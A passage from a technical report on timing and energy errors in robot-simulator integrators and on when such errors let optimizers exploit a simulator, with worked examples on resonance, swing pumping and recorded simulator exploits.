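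The relevant ω is the frequency of the fastest vibration in the model, including vibrations that controllers create. A light finger joint with an inertia of 10⁻⁴ kg·m² and a position gain of 1 N·m per radian vibrates at 100 radians per second, so hω is 0.2 at a 2 ms time step. Raising the gain to 100 N·m per radian raises hω to 2, which is the limit of stability.

Implicit methods can avoid the instability. Implicit Euler, for example, computes the spring force from the new position, which makes it stable at any time step. But at hω = 0.1, it removes about 1% of the energy in every step. Its oscillation is also too slow by a fraction of about (hω)²/3, an error eight times as large as Verlet's and opposite in sign.

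At large hω, a simulation can conserve energy well and still be wrong. Hairer and Lubich, in *Long-time energy conservation of numerical methods for oscillatory differential equations*, simulated a chain of alternating soft and stiff springs. Their methods solve the stiff part exactly and so remain stable beyond hω = 2. In their first set of tests, the total energy and the energy of the stiff springs stayed nearly constant "even for step sizes where the numerical solution is completely wrong". At large steps, most of the methods moved energy between the stiff springs incorrectly. When hω was almost exactly π, one method's energy error reached about 400,000 in a system whose energy was about 2.

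### Steps that change during the run

Richardson and Finn (2011), in *Symplectic integrators with adaptive time steps*, distinguish steps that vary with time from steps that depend on the state. The two kinds of step fail for different reasons.

When the time step follows a schedule, each update still preserves area. The variation acts like a periodic disturbance of the system, and at certain frequencies it makes the oscillation grow, much as a child on a swing gains height by shifting weight twice per cycle. For a first-order symplectic rule, Richardson and Finn let the time step vary as h₀(1 + ε cos Ωt) and derived that a spring of frequency ω is unstable when

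|ω − Ω/2| < ω²h₀ε/4

In one of their tests, ω = 5, Ω = 10, h₀ = 0.05 and ε = 0.4, so the time step varied between 0.03 and 0.07. By their equations, the energy at the centre of the unstable range grows by a factor of e every 4 time units. A circle of starting states stretched into a long, thin ellipse of the same area, so the method stayed symplectic while the energy grew exponentially. The unstable range is much narrower for Verlet, because its width is proportional to h₀² instead of h₀. A simulator that ties its physics step to a fluctuating display rate could have the same problem if the fluctuations were regular enough.

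An adaptive integrator usually chooses its step size based on the state, taking shorter steps when the motion is fast. Richardson and Finn describe these as equal steps in a new time variable whose rate depends on the state. In that variable, the equations no longer have the standard form that the symplectic theorem requires. An integrator that is symplectic with constant steps therefore loses its guarantee, and energy can drift.

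Their main repair, which others had used before them, treats real time as an additional coordinate with its own momentum. The enlarged system regains the standard form, so a symplectic integrator can advance it in equal steps of the new independent variable. When they applied this method to a nonlinear oscillator, the energy neither grew nor decayed. Ordinary error-controlled integrators don't use this construction. They may still give accurate energy and timing at a tight tolerance, but then the tolerance, rather than the theorem, limits the error.

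### Integrators in current robot simulators

None of the main stepping methods in MuJoCo, Drake or DART is symplectic on a general articulated robot, even those that use the formula textbooks call symplectic Euler.

MuJoCo's *XML Reference* lists Euler as the default integrator and 2 ms as the default time step, as of version 3.2. Drake, a robotics toolkit, uses a discrete model with equal steps if the time step is nonzero and a continuous model if it is zero, according to its *MultibodyPlant Class Template Reference*. Drake's *Discrete Models for Simulation* describes the discrete mode as preferred for its speed and robustness. The preferred solver for that mode is SAP, which handles contact as a convex optimization problem. In the continuous mode, users can choose any of Drake's integrators, with fixed or error-controlled steps, according to *Continuous Models for Simulation*.

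The documentation for the physics engine Newton describes `SolverSemiImplicit` as "a variational integrator that preserves energy". This is fair for point masses on undamped springs, but the solver's defaults include angular damping and a joint damping coefficient, so a robot simulated with those settings loses energy by design. Newton's *MuJoCo Integration* documents another solver, which uses a GPU version of MuJoCo.

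| Simulator and mode | Time step | Symplectic on an articulated robot? |
|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo, Euler | 2 ms by default | No |
| MuJoCo, `implicitfast` | 2 ms by default | No |
| MuJoCo, RK4 | 2 ms by default | No, but often conserves energy well |
| Drake, discrete | Chosen by the user | No |
| Drake, continuous | Fixed or error-controlled | Only if the chosen integrator is, with fixed steps |
| Newton, `SolverSemiImplicit` | Chosen by the user | Not with default damping |
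| Newton, MuJoCo solver | Chosen by the user | No |
| DART | Chosen by the user | No |

A test on the robot model itself is more informative for this purpose than the word "symplectic" in a manual, and it also works for an engine missing from the table, such as PhysX. The tester switches off the motors, damping, friction and contacts, releases the robot from a pose that produces fast motion, and records the total energy at every step, then repeats the run with half the time step. A steady drift that shrinks with the time step comes from the integrator.

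### A decision rule

Treat the remaining error as purely one of timing, apart from a bounded energy wobble, only if all of these conditions hold between the starting state and the event that decides the task:

1. The inertia is constant in the coordinates that the integrator uses, or the integrator is symplectic for changing inertia.
2. Every force comes from a smooth potential, so no motor, damper, friction or contact acts.
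3. The time step is constant, and hω is below about 0.5 for the fastest vibration. At that value, Verlet's energy wobble can already reach 7%.
4. The motion is regular, not chaotic.

Point masses on undamped springs can meet all four conditions, but a walking robot fails at least the second. If only an open-loop motor command violates the conditions, the integrator may still be sound, but a timing error can change how much work the motor does. In every other case, a run with a smaller time step is needed to show that any energy errors are too small to affect the result.

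## Deciding when a timing error is an exploit

A timing error is an exploit when it changes which behavior scores best. For example, a plan can pass every energy check and still succeed only because the simulated motion is too fast. If a plan finishes 40 milliseconds ahead of the true motion but its score is unaffected, the error is not an exploit.

### Reversed rankings

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this idea into a definition. The paper is about reinforcement learning inside a model of an environment, and a physics simulator is one such model. Every policy has a value, which is the total reward it earns on average, with the reward at each further step multiplied by another factor of γ, a number below 1. Write S for a policy's value in the simulator and R for its value in the true system. The simulator is exploitable if there are two policies A and B for which

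S(A) > S(B), but R(A) < R(B)

An optimizer working in the simulator would pick A over B, and in the true system that would be a mistake.

The definition concerns the order of plans, so a large error can be harmless. The bonus that plan A gets from the simulator is S(A) − R(A). A reversal requires A's bonus to exceed B's by more than B's true advantage, so an error that adds the same amount to every plan's score can't cause one. In one of the paper's examples, a three-state system, the model mixes the true transition probabilities with 30% pure chance, yet the policies in the family under study keep their order.

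To test whether the integrator is at fault, the "true system" should be the exact solution of the simulator's own equations, not the physical robot. If a plan fails on the robot but works in the exact solution, the cause is something other than the integrator, such as a wrong mass or a poor contact model.

The paper also proves that exploitability is almost unavoidable when the optimizer has many policies to choose from. In systems with finitely many states and actions, any policy set that contains an open region has a reversed pair, unless the two systems rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A set contains an open region if it includes a policy whose action probabilities can all change slightly in any direction without the policy leaving the set.

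The argument compares the direction of steepest improvement in the simulator with that in the true system at each policy. Unless the two directions coincide, some small change to the policy raises its simulated value and lowers its true value, so the two systems rank the policies before and after the change in opposite orders. If the directions coincide throughout the region, the two systems must rank all policies the same way. The result also holds within the set of nearly optimal policies, so discarding the bad ones doesn't help avoid reversals.

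The proof doesn't cover a robot's continuous positions and velocities, but a small example shows the same effect. Suppose a score depends only on when a gripper releases a ball. The score is 1 − (t/50)², where t is the release time in milliseconds relative to the best moment, so it is 1 at the best moment and falls to 0 when the release is 50 ms too early or too late. The simulated motion runs 5 ms early, so the simulated score peaks at t = −5.

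| Release time | Simulated score | True score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 ms early | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| 5 ms early | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| At the true optimum | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 35 ms late | 0.36 | 0.51 |

The first and last rows are a clear reversal, with a gap of 0.15 in each direction, so the simulator is exploitable by the definition. But a competent optimizer would release 5 ms early, losing 1% of the true score, rather than choose either of those rows. Knowing that a reversed pair exists therefore doesn't help much in estimating how much true score we lose by optimizing in this simulator. That loss depends on the plan the optimizer returns and on the best realistic alternative.

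The paper finds no general guarantee against reversals even when the optimizer chooses from a finite list of plans instead of a continuous range. But if the list is short, an engineer can check every ranking directly.

### The safe horizon

Since tiny reversals are almost always present, the paper also defines a version with a tolerance. Two models are ε-exploitable if some pair of policies is reversed by more than ε in both of them. A theorem then gives a horizon within which this cannot happen, under these assumptions:

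- The system has finitely many states, all of them reachable, and finitely many actions.
- Every reward lies between 0 and 1, and later rewards shrink by the factor γ per step. (For a different reward range, ε scales with the width of the range.)
- The two models differ only in their transition probabilities. The number δ is the largest total variation distance between their predictions for the next state, over all states and actions. This distance is the biggest disagreement about the probability of any set of outcomes.

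No pair of policies is then reversed by more than ε as long as

1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½[1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still count, which is 100 when γ = 0.99. With δ = 0.0001 and ε = 1, the right side is 101 steps. A simpler condition, 1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ), is also sufficient.

The theorem's bound is tight, because for some pairs of models any longer horizon allows a reversal of more than ε. For a given pair, though, it can be very conservative. In one example with γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.64, the bound allowed reversals of up to 8.52, while the largest actual reversal was 4.35.

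The formula is useless when applied directly to a deterministic simulator. The simulator predicts one next state with certainty, and the true system produces another. If the two states differ by even a nanometre, they have no outcome in common, so δ is 1. The safe horizon then shrinks to 1 + ε steps, the same as for the worst possible simulator.

A more useful bound has to take the size of the error into account. The paper doesn't derive one for integrators, so the following step is an original calculation, not one of its results. Suppose that, for any plan the optimizer can choose, the reward at step k differs between the simulator and the true system by at most ak. This is what a linearly growing timing error produces when the reward changes smoothly with timing. Write H for the effective horizon 1/(1 − γ). The discounted differences add up to at most aH(H − 1). A reversal of more than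 ε in both systems needs an error of more than ε in the value of at least one of the two policies, so none is possible if

H ≤ ½[1 + √(1 + 4ε/a)]

For long horizons, this is about √(ε/a), which is the paper's square-root rule with a in place of δ. Linear growth doesn't shorten the horizon further, because the theorem already allows for it. If two models can diverge with probability δ at each step, the chance that they have diverged grows at first in proportion to the number of steps. The new version helps because a is small whenever the timing error is small.

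For the spring from the first section with hω = 0.1, the phase error is 0.0000417 radians per step. If the reward changes by at most 1 per radian, then a = 0.0000417. With γ = 0.99, a policy's value can be as high as 100. The theorem with δ = 1 permits reversals of up to 99, whereas the linear version permits at most 0.41. Halving the time step over the same simulated time reduces the linear bound from 0.41% of the maximum value to 0.10%.

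The safe run length depends on how the task is scored. If only the state at step n counts, the largest possible reversal is a·n, so the safe run length is ε/a steps. For the same spring and a tolerance of ε = 0.1, that is about 2,400 steps, or 38 cycles. If the timing error grows with the square of time, as it usually does with non-symplectic methods, the safe run length for summed rewards is only about the cube root of ε/(2a) steps.

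A pass-or-fail reward has no finite a, because an arbitrarily small shift in time can change a plan's score from 0 to 1 if the plan is on the edge between passing and failing. This calculation therefore guarantees no horizon. Whether a timing error can change the score then depends on how close the optimized plan is to that edge.

### Is the error just a slightly different machine?

The main argument against worrying about timing errors is that the integrator almost exactly follows a modified system, which is a possible machine with a slightly wrong mass or stiffness. Every robot model already has errors in mass and stiffness, so the integrator only adds more error of the same kind, and usually not much.

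Frequency varies with the square root of stiffness, so the frequency error from simulating a 5 Hz vibration with Verlet is equivalent to a stiffness error twice as large in percentage terms.

| Time step | Speed-up | Equivalent stiffness error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 0.016% | 0.033% |
| 10 ms | 0.42% | 0.83% |

Few engineers know a robot's joint stiffness to 0.03%. A 1% error in measuring stiffness would change the vibration frequency by 0.5%, thirty times as much as Verlet does at a 2 ms time step. *The Open Ant* (Lupu, Spieler and colleagues, 2026) describes a small four-legged robot with a matching MuJoCo simulation. The team measured joint stiffness by pressing a leg on a kitchen scale and averaging five readings, and they calculated motor damping from a datasheet. They also found that one of their motor types responds a time step late, and had not yet included that delay in the simulation.

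The argument also holds for simple motor commands. If a motor pushes on the spring with a force that stays constant during each step, the Verlet method matches, to order h², the motion of a spring with a slightly different mass and stiffness and a slightly weaker motor. Under an open-loop plan, the simulated system therefore still behaves like a machine that someone could build.

One objection to this view is that an engineer would not always think to test the altered machine. With semi-implicit Euler, the earlier pendulum ran 0.6% fast or slow depending on which way it was moving at the start. A length that is off by about 1.2% could explain either error, but no single length explains both. Varying the length by 2% in either direction would cover each case separately, unless the engineer had first adjusted the length to fit one run and then used it for the other.

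The optimizer also chooses the trajectory, and the timing error depends on the trajectory. If it compares thousands of release angles for a pendulum, it will tend to return one for which the timing error happens to help.

Gradient-based methods do this directly. *Faster Policy Learning with Continuous-Time Gradients* (2020) points out that *back-propagation through time*, the standard way of calculating how a simulated outcome depends on each command, gives exact gradients of the discretized motion. An optimizer that follows those gradients moves toward higher simulator scores, even where the increase comes from the timing error.

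An optimizer can select plans that depend on the integrator's timing error. This is a real problem, but it applies just as much to a wrong stiffness, because the simulator uses one fixed stiffness value and the optimizer can tailor a plan to it. The phase errors from both sources grow in proportion to time, so their ratio stays the same however long the run. A plan that still works when the engineer varies the stiffness by 2% in either direction will usually tolerate an integration error equivalent to a 0.03% change in stiffness.

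The comparison with parameter uncertainty fails in some common situations. At a 10 ms time step, the integration error is nearly as large as the effect of a 1% stiffness error, so it uses up much of the margin. An engineer may also know a frequency much more precisely than the stiffness it depends on. Timing a 5 Hz vibration over 100 seconds with an error of 10 ms gives its frequency to within 0.01%, a smaller error than Verlet's at a 2 ms time step. Sometimes there is no physical machine to be uncertain about, as when a researcher claims that a plan solves a given set of equations.

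Pass-or-fail rewards add to the concern because a timing error of a few milliseconds can decide the entire score. But a plan with such a narrow margin would also fail on a real machine whose stiffness is 1% off. If the plan is meant for hardware, it makes sense to test it against all of these errors together. A plan that fails under small changes in stiffness is fragile whether or not the integrator contributed.

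### A misplaced optimum or an impossible success

A timing error that changes the result can have mild or severe consequences. In the release example, the true system can do everything the simulated one can, only 5 ms later. The optimum is misplaced, but shifting the command restores the full score. If the score is smooth, the uncorrected plan loses little, because the loss near a peak grows with the square of the timing error. If the score is pass-or-fail, the uncorrected plan may fail, but a successful plan still exists nearby.

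In other cases, the simulator shows a success that no trajectory of the true system can match. For example, suppose a flexible beam has two vibrations, one at exactly 1 Hz and one at exactly 5 Hz, each moving the tip by up to 1 cm. The beam starts motionless, with the slow vibration at its outward extreme and the fast one at its inward extreme. The task is to press a switch 1.95 cm from the tip's rest position, and the optimizer can choose only how long to wait.

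The true motion repeats every second and carries the tip no farther than 1.82 cm, so the tip never presses the switch. In a Verlet simulation with a 10 ms time step, the fast vibration gains about 4 ms per second on the slow one. Their outward peaks move closer together, and after about 14 seconds the simulated tip reaches the switch. After 25 seconds the peaks coincide, and the tip moves out almost 2 cm.

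The energy record would look normal, since neither vibration has gained energy. The simulated beam also does nothing mechanically impossible. Its two frequencies aren't in a ratio of exactly five to one, but no real beam's are. A real beam whose fast vibration was 0.8% stiffer than specified would also press the switch after a while. The beam in the equations could never press it. Success with a real beam depends on its exact frequency ratio, which the simulator gets wrong, so a waiting time chosen in the simulator would be right only by luck.

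This difference affects what an engineer should do. If the optimum is misplaced, the engineer needs a better clock or a small correction to the commands. If the success is impossible, the engineer has to change the task, the machine or the limits on the commands. To find out which applies, the engineer has to optimize again in an accurate simulation, because replaying the old commands can fail in either case.

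### Open-loop plans and feedback policies

The two kinds of controller respond very differently to the same timing error. An open-loop plan is a sequence of inputs with no feedback; *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022) describes open-loop trajectory optimization this way. Such plans are common, and *A Review of Differentiable Simulators* (2024) describes several works that optimize them with gradients and solve benchmark tasks more efficiently than reinforcement learning does.

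An open-loop plan sends its commands at preset times, so its last command is mistimed relative to the intended motion by the full accumulated timing error. For the 5 Hz vibration with a 10 ms time step, that error was 41 ms after 10 seconds.

A feedback policy can act on what it observes rather than on the clock. Suppose the policy closes a gripper when it sees the vibrating part approach the centre, and its last observation comes 20 ms before the catch. The part's real position at that moment already reflects its motion over the previous 10 seconds, so only the timing error from the last 20 ms remains, which is less than 0.1 ms. The simulator may have shown the part reaching that position at the wrong time, but this doesn't affect when the policy closes the gripper relative to the part's motion.

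Some controllers lie in between. In one of their learning methods, Lupu and colleagues used fixed half-second sequences of joint commands, and a feedback policy chose the next sequence from the latest observation. That policy learned on the physical robot, so a simulator's timing error couldn't have shaped its walk, although they chose its learning settings in simulation. If someone trained such a controller in a simulator with a 10 ms time step, a 5 Hz vibration would get about 2 ms ahead during each sequence, and the policy would correct for this using the next observation.

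Feedback gives this protection only when the policy can infer the relevant phase from its observations. A policy that receives the joint angles but not the vibration of a flexible gripper cannot correct the gripper's phase. A policy that receives the time as an input, or counts steps in memory, may learn to act on schedule like an open-loop plan. An engineer can test for this by starting the motion slightly earlier or later without changing the policy's clock. A policy that relies on feedback should shift its actions by the same amount.

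Feedback cannot correct timing errors after the last action that affects the outcome. Once a robot has thrown a ball, better observations of the ball don't help. If the simulated mechanism responds too quickly to each command, the policy may also learn slightly wrong reactions that no observation corrects. These errors depend on the short time between an action and its effect, so they don't accumulate over the run.

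Unlike a fixed plan, a policy that uses feedback can also react at every step, and so drive a joint or a contact at the highest frequency the controller allows, where a simulator is least accurate. Several recorded exploits involve such rapid motion.

### Recorded cases

Most documented exploits of physics simulators involve energy or contact. Sims warned in 1994 that evolving creatures would inevitably find any bug that leaked energy, and even round-off errors. In some of his runs, creatures exploited a mistake in how the simulator handled momentum and moved by hitting themselves with their paddles. His simulator used an adaptive Runge–Kutta method, so the long-run energy guarantee of a symplectic integrator didn't apply.

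The clearest case of an optimizer exploiting an integrator is also about energy. It comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 32 first-hand anecdotes selected from 90 submissions. One of its four categories, "unintended debugging", covers evolution that finds and uses unknown bugs. According to a 2018 blog summary of the same title, one project evolved swimming creatures in a simulator with a simple Euler integrator that worked well for typical motion. The creatures learned to twitch small body parts quickly, and the accumulated integration errors gave them "free energy".

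If the integrator was explicit Euler, that would help explain why small, fast movements worked. Its energy gain per step on a spring is proportional to the square of the frequency, so a vibration ten times as fast gains energy about a hundred times as quickly. Rapid motion would push a swimmer towards the same error, although a swimmer isn't a free spring. Symplectic integrators don't produce this steady gain on a spring, so the case isn't evidence that an optimizer can exploit the phase error they still have.

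Lupu and colleagues describe a contact exploit in detail from early experiments with the Open Ant robot. Some policies earned high rewards for moving forward in simulation by rapidly jittering the robot's feet, but the same motion didn't move the real robot. They reproduced the problem by sending high-frequency commands to the simulated motors and watching whether the robot slid, and they stopped the sliding by changing two MuJoCo settings for the softness and damping of contacts. That points to the contact model but doesn't rule out a contribution from the integrator, because a contact's stiffness also determines how many time steps each cycle of its vibration spans, and their account of the fix doesn't mention a run with a smaller time step.

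The same project gives a direct example of reversed rankings. Lupu and colleagues trained 2,304 policies in simulation, picked ten whose simulated speeds ranged from 13 to 23 cm per second, and ran each on the robot for ten minutes without further learning. All ten walked in the right direction, but the best policy in simulation ranked sixth on the robot. By the definition above, the simulator is exploitable relative to the robot if the measured order is reliable. The cause could be friction, motor delay, the cable that sometimes tangled with the legs, or chance variation between runs, and nothing in the experiment points to timing error in particular.

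*Physics-Informed Policy Optimization via Analytic Dynamics Regularization* (Chandra, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) does claim, several times, that learned policies jitter because they exploit the simulator's integration errors. Its method, PIPER, penalizes actions that don't fit the robot's equations of motion. In a pushing task, PIPER reduced the final distance from the target from 12.4 to 8.1 mm and cut the variation in success rate by almost half.

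Those results don't test the claim about integration. Chandra and colleagues ran their experiments in one simulator, MuJoCo, with a time step of 2 ms, and report no comparison with a smaller step or another integrator. The penalty might help just because it encourages smoother actions. The scores are also some evidence against an exploit. If jitter had earned extra reward from integration errors, suppressing it should have made the policy perform worse in that same simulator, but the smoother policies were more accurate there. Jitter may still have increased reward early in training and trapped the ordinary policies in a poor solution, but testing that would also require an experiment with different time steps.

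Other reports are too vague to classify. The University of Tsukuba's *EC surprising us again* (2026) describes a simulated robot that evolved to fly away by exploiting a bug in the physics simulation, but does not specify whether the bug involved energy, contacts or something else.

The closest result on timing is in *Describing Physics For Physical Reasoning* (2020), which presents a method for planning motions with bounces. It reports that the optimizer also had to adjust the length of the time steps to get the bounces right. The physics determines how long each bounce interval lasts, and a fixed grid of steps may not fit it. No false success depended on the choice of time step, so this isn't an exploit, and it doesn't involve the slow phase drift of a symplectic integrator.

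A brief literature search found no experiment showing that an optimizer exploited phase error specifically, but the search was too limited to show that none exists. A convincing experiment would need an optimized plan that scores higher than an alternative at the original time step but lower when both are replayed at a much smaller time step. The energy would have to stay nearly the same in both replays, and contacts would have to be absent or unchanged, so that timing was the only explanation.

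## Testing tasks that depend on resonance

A frequency error of a fraction of a per cent is barely noticeable in a single oscillation. It matters more when a machine builds up motion by pushing repeatedly at the right rate, as when it shakes a part loose or pumps a swing. The score then depends on how closely the pushes match the mechanism's natural frequency, which the simulator gets slightly wrong.

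An oscillator responds most strongly when the force on it varies at its natural frequency ω, an effect called resonance. Santa Fe Institute's *Driven harmonic motion* explains that even a weak force at this frequency can produce a large swing. Damping determines how sharp the resonance is. If a damper adds −γv to the acceleration, the quality factor is Q = ω/γ. After a single push, the swing falls to 37% of its size in about Q/π cycles. Under a steady drive, the oscillator holds at least half its peak energy only while the drive stays within ω/(2Q) of the natural frequency. For a 5 Hz vibration with a Q of 100, the decay takes about 32 cycles and the drive must stay within 0.025 Hz of the natural frequency.

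### A spring driven at its numerical frequency

A motor adds F cos(Ωt) to the acceleration of an undamped 5 Hz spring that starts at rest, and an optimizer sets the drive frequency Ω to make the swing as large as possible. With Verlet or semi-implicit Euler and a 10 ms time step, the simulated spring oscillates at its numerical frequency of 5.021 Hz, so the optimizer selects that frequency. This is δ = 0.13 radians per second above the true spring's frequency.

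In the simulator, the motor and the spring stay in step and the amplitude grows steadily, by about F/(2ω) per second. The true spring moves as

x = [2F/(Ω² − ω²)] · sin(δt/2) · sin((Ω + ω)t/2)

The last factor is the fast oscillation, and the rest is an amplitude that rises and falls slowly. Since δ is small, Ω² − ω² is close to 2ωδ, and dividing the true amplitude by the simulated one gives

real amplitude / simulated amplitude = |sin(δt/2)| / (δt/2)

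Suppose the motor is strong enough to add 1 cm of amplitude per second in the simulator.

| Time | Simulated amplitude | Real amplitude | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 s | 6 cm | 5.8 cm | 97% |
| 12 s | 12 cm | 10.8 cm | 90% |
| 24 s | 24 cm | 15.3 cm | 64% |
| 36 s | 36 cm | 10.9 cm | 30% |
| 48 s | 48 cm | 0.1 cm | 0.2% |

(The exact update rule makes the simulated amplitude grow another 1.3% faster, which the table leaves out.)

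The motor gets ahead of the true spring's velocity by an angle of δt/2. After 24 seconds the gap reaches a quarter of a cycle, and from then on the pushes slow the spring down. By 48 seconds the motor has taken back all the energy it supplied. This rise and fall in the spring's energy is called beating.

The simulation would pass an energy check, because the simulated spring gains as much energy as the motor puts in, to within about 2.5%.

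The loss is small at first because it grows with the square of the phase error. When a freely swinging simulated spring would be one radian ahead, the driven one has lost only 4% of its amplitude. With a 2 ms time step, δ is 0.005 radians per second, and the loss after 24 seconds is less than 0.1%. Reaching the 64% point would take ten minutes.

### Retuning the drive

Driving the true spring at 5.000 Hz restores the steady growth. After 24 seconds, the two choices compare as follows.

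| Drive frequency | Simulated amplitude | Real amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| 5.021 Hz | about 24 cm | about 15 cm |
| 5.000 Hz | about 15 cm | about 24 cm |

The first drive performs better than the second in the simulator but worse in the true system, so this is an exploit by the definition in the previous section. An ordinary optimizer would find it just by climbing to the peak of the simulated resonance. The error only shifts the optimum, though, and lowering the drive frequency by 0.4% recovers the full swing.

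The outcome is worse if the drive frequency is fixed. Suppose the motor runs only at 5.021 Hz, without pausing, and the optimizer chooses only how long to run it to reach a swing of 20 cm. The simulated spring reaches 20 cm after about 20 seconds, but the true spring never gets beyond 15.3 cm, so the plan works only in simulation. If the plan could pause the motor for 24 seconds while the true spring kept swinging, the pushes would line up with the motion again and the amplitude could grow past that limit.

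With a motor fixed at 5.000 Hz, the timing error instead makes a working plan fail in simulation. The simulated spring's oscillation grows and shrinks in beats without reaching the target, so an engineer would reject the plan. Audits of plans that succeed in simulation never catch this mistake.

An engineer can tell which case applies by running the task at a range of drive frequencies, finding the best one, and repeating the sweep with half the time step. Halving the step cuts the numerical shift to a quarter, so the peak should move down by three quarters of the original shift. If the peak stays where it was, the integrator isn't responsible for its position. A run of T seconds can't distinguish frequencies much closer together than 1/T, so separating frequencies 0.021 Hz apart takes a run of about 48 seconds. For the same reason, a gap this small can't much reduce performance on a task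 that lasts only a few seconds.

### How light the damping must be

Damping limits the damage because it makes the oscillator forget old pushes, and it also widens the resonance. The real vibration falls to half its peak energy, or 71% of its peak amplitude, when the frequency gap equals half the resonance width. The gap is about ω(hω)²/24 and half the width is ω/(2Q). Setting them equal gives the threshold

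Q = 12/(hω)²

| Vibration | Time step | hω | Threshold Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Hz | 2 ms | 0.063 | about 3,000 |
| 5 Hz | 10 ms | 0.31 | about 120 |
| 20 Hz | 2 ms | 0.25 | about 190 |
| 80 Hz | 2 ms | 1.0 | about 12 |

(At hω = 1 the approximation is a little off, and the exact frequency formula gives 10.6.)

For any other Q, the steady amplitude of the real vibration is 1/√(1 + r²) times what it would be with a well-tuned drive, where r is Q divided by the threshold. The amplitude is 3% lower when Q is a quarter of the threshold and 90% lower when Q is ten times the threshold.

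These figures describe the steady state, which a high-Q vibration takes a long time to reach. A 5 Hz vibration with a Q of 3,000 needs more than three minutes to build up to 63% of its final amplitude, and in a shorter run the undamped formula is the better guide. Whether or not the run reaches the steady state, mistuning will reduce the amplitude only slightly if the accumulated phase error stays well below one radian over the run length or the ringing time 2Q/ω, whichever is shorter. At the threshold Q, the phase error over one ringing time is exactly one radian.

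Implicit damping also shifts the frequency, as in the earlier 1 Hz example. This matters for a clock time but hardly at all for resonance, because a damper strong enough to shift the frequency noticeably also widens the peak. The shift is only hω/2 times half the resonance width. For the 5 Hz spring with a 10 ms time step, it is 16% of the half-width, which would reduce the amplitude by about 1%.

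A mode is usually a problem only if it is stiff, lightly damped and simulated with coarse time steps, so modes with all three properties are the ones worth checking. A joint under a position controller tuned to settle without overshoot has a Q of about 0.5, so it has no resonance for timing error to shift. A bare metal beam attached to that joint is a much better candidate. Its Q in the simulator is π times the number of cycles the vibration takes to fall to 37% of its starting amplitude after the drive is switched off.

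A high Q also makes the plan sensitive to errors in the model's stiffness, which can mistune the drive just as the integrator's timing error can. An engineer who can't measure the machine's resonant frequency to within half the resonance width has to retune the drive on the machine even if the integrator's timing is exact.

### Pumping a swing

A person standing on a swing can make it go higher without a push by repeatedly squatting and standing up. Standing up shortens the pendulum's effective length, and squatting lengthens it. Brown University's *Pumping swing* describes this movement, which happens twice per swing cycle, so the drive runs at twice the swing's natural frequency. This effect is called parametric resonance. Bretherton finds in lecture notes that the swing's amplitude grows fastest when the pendulum shortens at the bottom of its arc and lengthens at the top.

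If the length varies by a small fraction ε either way, in a smooth wave, Bretherton's solution gives a growth rate of s = 3εω/4. Let δ again be the gap between the swing's true frequency and the one for which the pump was timed. Averaging the motion over a cycle gives two equations for the amplitude r and for φ, the angle by which the swing lags its best phase relative to the pump:

ṙ = s·r·cos 2φ  
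φ̇ = δ − s·sin 2φ

The second equation shows why a pumped swing behaves differently from a driven spring. When δ is smaller than s, φ settles where sin 2φ = δ/s. The pump locks the swing's phase to its own, so the phase error stops accumulating and the amplitude keeps growing, at the slightly lower rate √(s² − δ²).

With a length change of 5% either way, s is 3.75% of ω. Even at hω = 0.31, where the frequency error is 0.42%, the true swing would lag by a constant 3° and its growth rate would fall by 0.6%. The pump fails completely only if ε is below about (hω)²/18, or 0.55% in this case. Friction raises that limit, since the pump must also replace the energy lost in each cycle. *Long-term analysis of a swing using the two-timing method* (Bae, 2005) likewise finds that the amplitude changes exponentially with time, with an exponent set by pumping and friction. A pump that barely overcomes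 friction in the simulator could therefore fail to overcome it in reality.

*The pumping of a swing from the standing position* (1996), however, argues that on a common playground swing, even standing pumping acts mostly as a direct drive on an oscillator. In that case, a timed pump can produce beats, as in the driven spring, and the Q test is the right one.

Each swing also takes longer at large angles. With a 5% length change, pumping timed for small swings can no longer keep the swing in step beyond about 50°, in the simulator or in reality. Reaching larger angles requires slowing the pumping as the swing grows.

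*Optimal strategies for kiiking* (Bryde, Davenport and Mahadevan, 2023) studies an extreme case. Kiiking is an Estonian sport in which an athlete pumps a rigid swing, about 7 metres long, until it goes over the top. The model is a pendulum whose length the athlete can change at a limited speed and with limited power. Kiiking athletes typically change the length by 4 to 8% either way. The energy gained in each cycle depended sensitively on when the athlete started to stand up. If power isn't the limit, the best moment comes later as the amplitude grows.

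Optimal control solved the task with a sequence of switching times, an open-loop plan. Reinforcement learning solved it with a feedback policy that uses the angle, momentum and length to choose whether to stand, squat or do nothing. The two solutions were nearly identical in the model, with small differences in the switching times. On a real swing with a slightly different period, the fixed times would drift away from the motion, but the policy would still signal standing as the swing passed the bottom.

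The integrator adds very little timing error for a swing this long. The period is about 5 seconds, so at a 10 ms time step Verlet makes small swings too fast by only about 6 parts in a million. But a fixed schedule becomes more sensitive to errors near the top, where a small difference in energy changes the period a lot. In the earlier pendulum example, raising the release angle from 150° to 170° adds only 6% to the energy but 39% to the period. If one badly timed stand leaves the swing short of energy, the swing comes back early and the next stand is even further off.

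A pump triggered by the observed angle avoids this chain of errors, and the same method works for the driven spring. A controller that keeps its push in phase with the observed velocity would bring the true spring to 24 cm after 24 seconds, even if nobody knew the spring's exact frequency. *Towards a more realistic description of swing pumping* (2010) finds that a rider who rocks instead of standing and squatting gains the most by rocking at the return points, where the swing changes direction, so those points are a natural trigger.

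However, feedback helps only if the controller doesn't set the frequency in advance. The control law in *Swinging a playground swing* (2022) uses the observed state, but it steers the motion towards a cycle whose dominant frequency is a controller parameter. An engineer who tuned that parameter in a simulator could end up driving the real swing at the simulator's numerical frequency.

Another thing to check in a simulated swing is how the simulator handles velocity-dependent force. A demonstration from the University of British Columbia shows that the equation of motion for a pendulum of changing length L contains the term 2(L′/L)θ′, where θ′ is the angular velocity. A simulator that steps velocities has to handle this term, and any energy error it causes mixes with the energy from the pump. The term disappears when the equations are written in terms of angular momentum, as Bryde and colleagues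 do.

### Frequency shifts measured in simulated molecules

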